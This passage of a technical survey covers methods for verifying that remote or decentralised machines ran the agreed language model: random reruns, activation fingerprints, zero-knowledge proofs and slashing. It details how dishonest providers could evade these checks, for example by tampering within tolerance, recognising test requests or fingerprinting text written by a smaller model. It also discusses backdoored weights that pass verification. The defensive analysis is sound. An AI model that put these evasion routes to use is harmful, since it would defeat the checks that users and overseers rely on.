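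Bui and colleagues accept that no defence will stop every attack. They call a system secure if its performance stays above an agreed minimum under any attack, and propose using generative models to keep generating new attacks while the defences adapt. This is better than testing once against a fixed list. But nobody can test every attack, and a simulation includes only those its models can generate, so a system may stay above the minimum only because the simulated attacks are weak.

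For a split model, the test also has to include attackers at the cut. A defence that withstands PGD on the input may never have been tested against a stage that sends an entirely different row of activations, and a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes does not restrict what such a stage can send.

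## Checking that a remote device computed what it should

A user who sends work to an unknown machine has to check whether it ran the agreed weights on the agreed input. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a dishonest provider could save money or increase profit, including storing the weights in fewer bits, compressing the cache, pruning the model and adding hidden instructions to the prompt. Honest providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

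### Why honest machines disagree

Rerunning a computation and comparing the results is not a reliable way to check a remote device, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order on a graphics processor depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights was given the same prompt 1,000 times. It always took the most likely token, yet it produced 80 different answers, since one changed token affects all the later ones.

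Software that fixes the order of additions can make identical machines agree exactly. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the serving program SGLang has adopted such software. The software doesn't make different types of graphics card agree. A checker can still stop small differences from growing by feeding the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in one pass, instead of writing a new answer. The checker then examines each token in the context of the tokens that the provider produced. Reading a text this way is often three to five times as fast as writing it.

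Some numerical noise remains, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can make changes small enough to be accepted too. In the linear "cat" classifier, 1,000 changes of 0.01 moved the score by 1, and a checker who allowed differences of 0.01 would have accepted all of them.

It is also unclear how much tolerance is reasonable. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model in two standard programs and found that the choice of program could affect the results as much as compressing the cache to 8 bits. They treated the compression as a fault to detect and left the second program out of their main baseline, but a customer might set the tolerance differently.

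### Rerunning a random sample

The provider can keep the input and output of every step, and someone with the same weights can rerun a few of them at random. In Petals, the user's program already receives the output at every cut, so it could send some of the same inputs to a second server that holds the same blocks. If the checker reruns a share q of the steps and the attacker tampers with m of them, the chance of catching at least one false step is

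P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If the attacker tampers with ten steps and the checker reruns 1% of all steps, the chance P of catching the attacker is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Raising P to 95% requires rerunning a fraction q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% of steps. At a rate of 1%, P reaches 95% only when the attacker tampers with about 300 steps. Checking 1% of steps is therefore a good way to catch a provider who always serves a cheaper model, but it has a 99% chance of missing a single answer altered for a particular victim.

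The formula assumes that checking a false step always exposes it. If checks detect only half of the false steps they examine, rerunning 1% of the steps catches an attacker who falsifies ten steps about 5% of the time, and raising that to 95% requires rerunning 52% of the steps. If the tampering stays within the tolerance, even rerunning every step won't reveal it.

The provider also must not know in advance which steps the checker will choose. Karvonen and colleagues point out that users can already test providers of open models by asking for answers in which the model always picks the most likely token. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and run the right model only for them.

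Another way to save work is to check only parts of each computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree. This is a short fingerprint of a long list that later lets the provider prove what any single entry was. The provider then reveals the values along randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12. The proof was about 1.7 MB, or roughly twice that with the weights the checker needs. The method assumes that a different computation produces recognisably different values. Experiments support this assumption, but it is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee, and the chosen paths might miss an attack that changes only a few values.

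Rerunning a whole step requires the weights, so outsiders can't do it for a private model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) moves the rerun into a trusted execution environment and uses 32-bit arithmetic as the reference. Its tests cover a provider who replaces a 70-billion-weight Llama with an 8-billion-weight one, and another provider who stores the weights in 8 bits.

### Fingerprints of activations and tokens

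A provider can send a compact fingerprint of its activations with each answer, so the checker can compare more than the text. TOPLOC takes the last row of activations once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 largest values, because rounding affects them least.

To save space, TOPLOC encodes these values as a polynomial instead of listing their positions. Suppose the two largest values are 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7. The line 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider can send just the numbers 2 and −1. The checker runs the model, finds its own largest values at positions 3 and 7, and uses the line to calculate the provider's values there. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points and a higher-degree polynomial. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full activations.

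The comparison allows for rounding. Computers store a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, such as 6 = 1.5 × 2². TOPLOC rejects the answer if the power of two differs for more than 38 of the 128 values. It also limits the differences between the fractions when the powers match. Runs with the correct model and prompt had at most 28 mismatched powers, even with different graphics cards and software. When the provider added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, there were at least 67, and when it used another model, at least 125.

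Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy in detecting other models, altered prompts and a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. However, they acknowledge that 8-bit and 16-bit weights are hard to tell apart and that slight fine-tuning is harder to detect than a change of model. A backdoored copy might therefore pass the check until someone uses the trigger.

The fingerprint also doesn't show where the text came from. A provider can write an answer with a small model, or by hand, and then run the large model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint.

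In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used TOPLOC in a real training run that strangers could join. Volunteers' machines generated answers for the reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-weight model, and trusted validators checked a random subset, usually within a minute. Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%. The validators also ran tests to catch what TOPLOC misses. They looked for answers with many tokens to which the large model gave a low probability, which suggests that a smaller model wrote the answers. They also rejected answers that ended implausibly early, and assigned the questions themselves so that volunteers couldn't pick easy ones.

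These tests might still miss the false sum that Blagoev and colleagues planted in shared reinforcement learning, because one wrong digit hardly affects the pattern of probabilities in an answer of several thousand tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues deal with the choice of tokens more directly. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise g_i to each logit z_i and taking the highest total:

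s_i = z_i + T · g_i

T is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the noise is 0.1 and 0.9, and T is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider picks the second token. If the provider claims the first, the checker records a gap of 0.3, far more than rounding would normally cause. This method, Token-DiFR, needs only the answer and the seed. More than 98% of tokens from honest providers matched the checker's exactly.

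Token-DiFR reliably detected weights stored in 4 bits within 300 tokens. Subtler changes required more tokens. A compressed cache took about 1,000 to 5,000, because the compression left most tokens unchanged. The method was poor at detecting the smallest changes to the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model when the honest baseline included several types of graphics card. One of these changes, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, became easy to detect when the checker used the same hardware as the provider. These results also come from averaging over a batch, so an attacker who alters one token in one answer could go undetected.

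A companion method, Activation-DiFR, sends a random projection of the activations, a short row of numbers that roughly preserves distances between the full rows. It needed two to four tokens to detect 4-bit weights. When detecting the compressed cache on mixed hardware, it reached an AUC of 0.999 with about 7 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model wrote the answer.

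### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a model's answer without having its weights. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then proves that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer from the prompt. Most current proof systems for language models use a method called sumcheck, which lets the checker verify a very long sum without adding it up.

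Suppose the provider claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. It first adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 5x + 3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, picks a random value such as x = 4, and finds g(4) = 23. The provider must now show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23, so it sends f(4, y) as h(y) = 7y + 8. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23, picks y = 5, and compares h(5) = 43 with f(4, 5), which is also 43.

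To claim a total of 12, the provider would have to send a false line at the start. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so checking at a random x almost always exposes the false one. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so 30 rounds can cover a billion terms.

These proofs use whole numbers, so the provider has to serve an integer version of the model, with lookup tables in place of functions such as softmax. Proof systems also keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that divisor were 7, a provider could claim that 3 × 4 = 5, because 12 and 5 both leave a remainder of 5. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by proving that every value stays below the divisor, which is about 2³¹.

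Proving has become much faster since zkLLM, a 2024 system. According to Solberg, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. (Ong and colleagues treat both times as per-token figures, and so estimate 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.) Sable proves 4,096 tokens for a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, at a hardware cost of 6.4 cents. The proof takes about 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's integer program, and about 90 times as long as computing them with ordinary 8-bit software.

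FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. It has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor and an overhead of 72 to 94 times. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

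The next table compares these proofs with the fingerprint methods. For the two DiFR methods, it lists the false-alarm rate at which Karvonen and colleagues measured detection.

| Method | Weights in tested models | Added work for the provider | Data sent | Time to check | False alarms | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8–70 billion | About 1% in INTELLECT-2 | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 81 ms for a 13-billion-weight model | None in its tests | Every other model and altered prompt tested |
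| Token-DiFR | 8–30 billion | None | Only the answer | One pass through the model | Up to 1% | 4-bit weights, within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | 8–30 billion | Making the fingerprints | Under 1 to 30 bytes per token | One pass through the model | Up to 1% | 4-bit weights, within about 4 tokens |
| Sable | 30–32 billion | 85–122 s for 4,096 tokens | 106–165 MiB | 19–27 s | None by design | Any departure from the integer model |
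| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 s | None by design | A checked token that the integer model would not choose |

"None by design" applies only if the provider serves the integer model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. A provider therefore can't serve customers with ordinary software and prove exact answers afterwards. The integer version may also be slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher.

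FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens and doesn't check random sampling. Its main benchmark checked one token per request, though Anthropic also tested checking every token in a reply and found no measurable loss of speed. Sable checks the whole answer, including sampling and the decision to stop, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a private model's weights.

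*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to produce proofs for ordinary 16-bit and 8-bit serving, and reports no false rejections in nearly four million tested blocks and rows. But the longest proof time it gives for its main method is 450 seconds, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and its argument that the proofs reveal nothing is incomplete.

### Checking a training step

A checker who reruns inference needs the weights, the input and perhaps a random seed. To rerun a training step in a pipeline, the checker also needs the stage's weights from before the step, the optimiser's running averages, and the gradients that arrived from the next stage. For one of 20 equal stages in a 7-billion-weight model, the weights take up 0.7 GB at 16 bits each. Adam's two running averages add 2.8 GB at 4 bytes per number. Every check would therefore move about 3.5 GB and give another machine a copy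 of the stage, which makes theft easier.

The participant also has to commit to its weights after every step, before learning which steps the checker will choose. Otherwise it could change the weights between two steps and still show that each step was correct on its own. The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment added to its weights ten times. If each addition counted as one false step, checking 1% of the steps would have had about a 10% chance of catching the attacker.

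An attacker could also spread the change over many more steps. If the checker tolerates a difference of 0.0001 in each weight per step, the attacker can move a weight by 0.5 in 5,000 steps and pass every check. This is less of a danger during inference, where the weights don't change and errors can't build up from one request to the next.

Proofs of training avoid the tolerance, but they are still slow. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves a complete step of LoRA fine-tuning, including the backward pass and the update. Proving a step with one training example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, not counting commitments. At those speeds, separate proofs for 10,000 examples would take two weeks to a month. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model, so it would be practical to prove only a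 tiny sample of a large training run.

INTELLECT-2 avoids the problem by having strangers' machines generate answers while trusted machines do all the weight updates. This works because generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. It doesn't help organisers who want strangers to do the training too.

Even a perfect check of every step verifies only the arithmetic. If the data contains 250 poisoned documents, correctly computed training still produces a backdoored model. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes proofs that a model was trained on an approved dataset, without revealing the dataset, but someone still has to make sure that the dataset is clean.

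### Correct execution of a bad model

All of these methods check a computation against an agreed model. If the agreed weights contain a backdoor, a machine that runs them correctly on an input with the trigger will produce the attacker's answer and pass every test. An adversarial sample passes too, because the error comes from the agreed model processing the agreed input. FlashProve's tests used a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick released by a third party. A valid proof shows that an answer came from that version, but not whether the third party had tampered with the model.

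The agreement also has to cover the chat template and the rounded weights that the machine runs, because a fingerprint of the original weights would miss a backdoor in either. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) concerns computationally trivial weights. For instance, a provider might commit to a large model whose weights are mostly zero, so the customer would get a valid proof about a model that does very little.

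Verification still helps against backdoors when someone has already examined the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether the running model is the one outside experts evaluated. Results from scanners and safety tests apply only to the version tested, and a proof can show that the provider hasn't replaced it.

### Deposits, reputation and false identities

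A network that checks only a sample of answers relies on penalties to discourage cheating. In INTELLECT-2, a rejected file led to the participant's removal and a financial penalty, known as slashing. If a provider saves 1 cent per answer by using a smaller model, and the network checks 1% of answers, the penalty has to exceed $1 to make cheating unprofitable, which is easy to arrange. But if a backdoor is worth $100,000 to an attacker who has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million, a deposit few volunteers could afford.

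Harsh penalties also make false alarms more damaging. If a check wrongly rejects one honest file in 10,000, a participant who submits 1,000 checked files has about a 10% chance of losing its deposit and its place. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors. Someone could use such prompts to get an honest competitor expelled. A second check on different hardware before any penalty would reduce this risk but would require more computation.

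Networks can also keep a record of each participant's past work and give more work to those with good records. This rewards reliability, but an attacker can behave honestly for months and then cheat once when it matters. Removal is a weak punishment if the attacker can return under a new name, and a new cryptographic address takes almost no effort to create. Requiring a deposit and a waiting period for each identity makes such a Sybil attack more expensive and slower. Verifying people's legal identities would be more effective, but would close the network to anonymous participants.

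False identities are more dangerous when the participants check each other. If three randomly chosen participants vote on each disputed result, an attacker with 10% of the identities controls the majority about 3% of the time. With 30%, the attacker does so about 22% of the time, which is enough to approve many false results and blame many honest machines. Jaghouar and colleagues avoided these votes by running trusted validators, but this required every participant to trust the organisers. With a cryptographic proof, users can check the result themselves, however many false identities there are.
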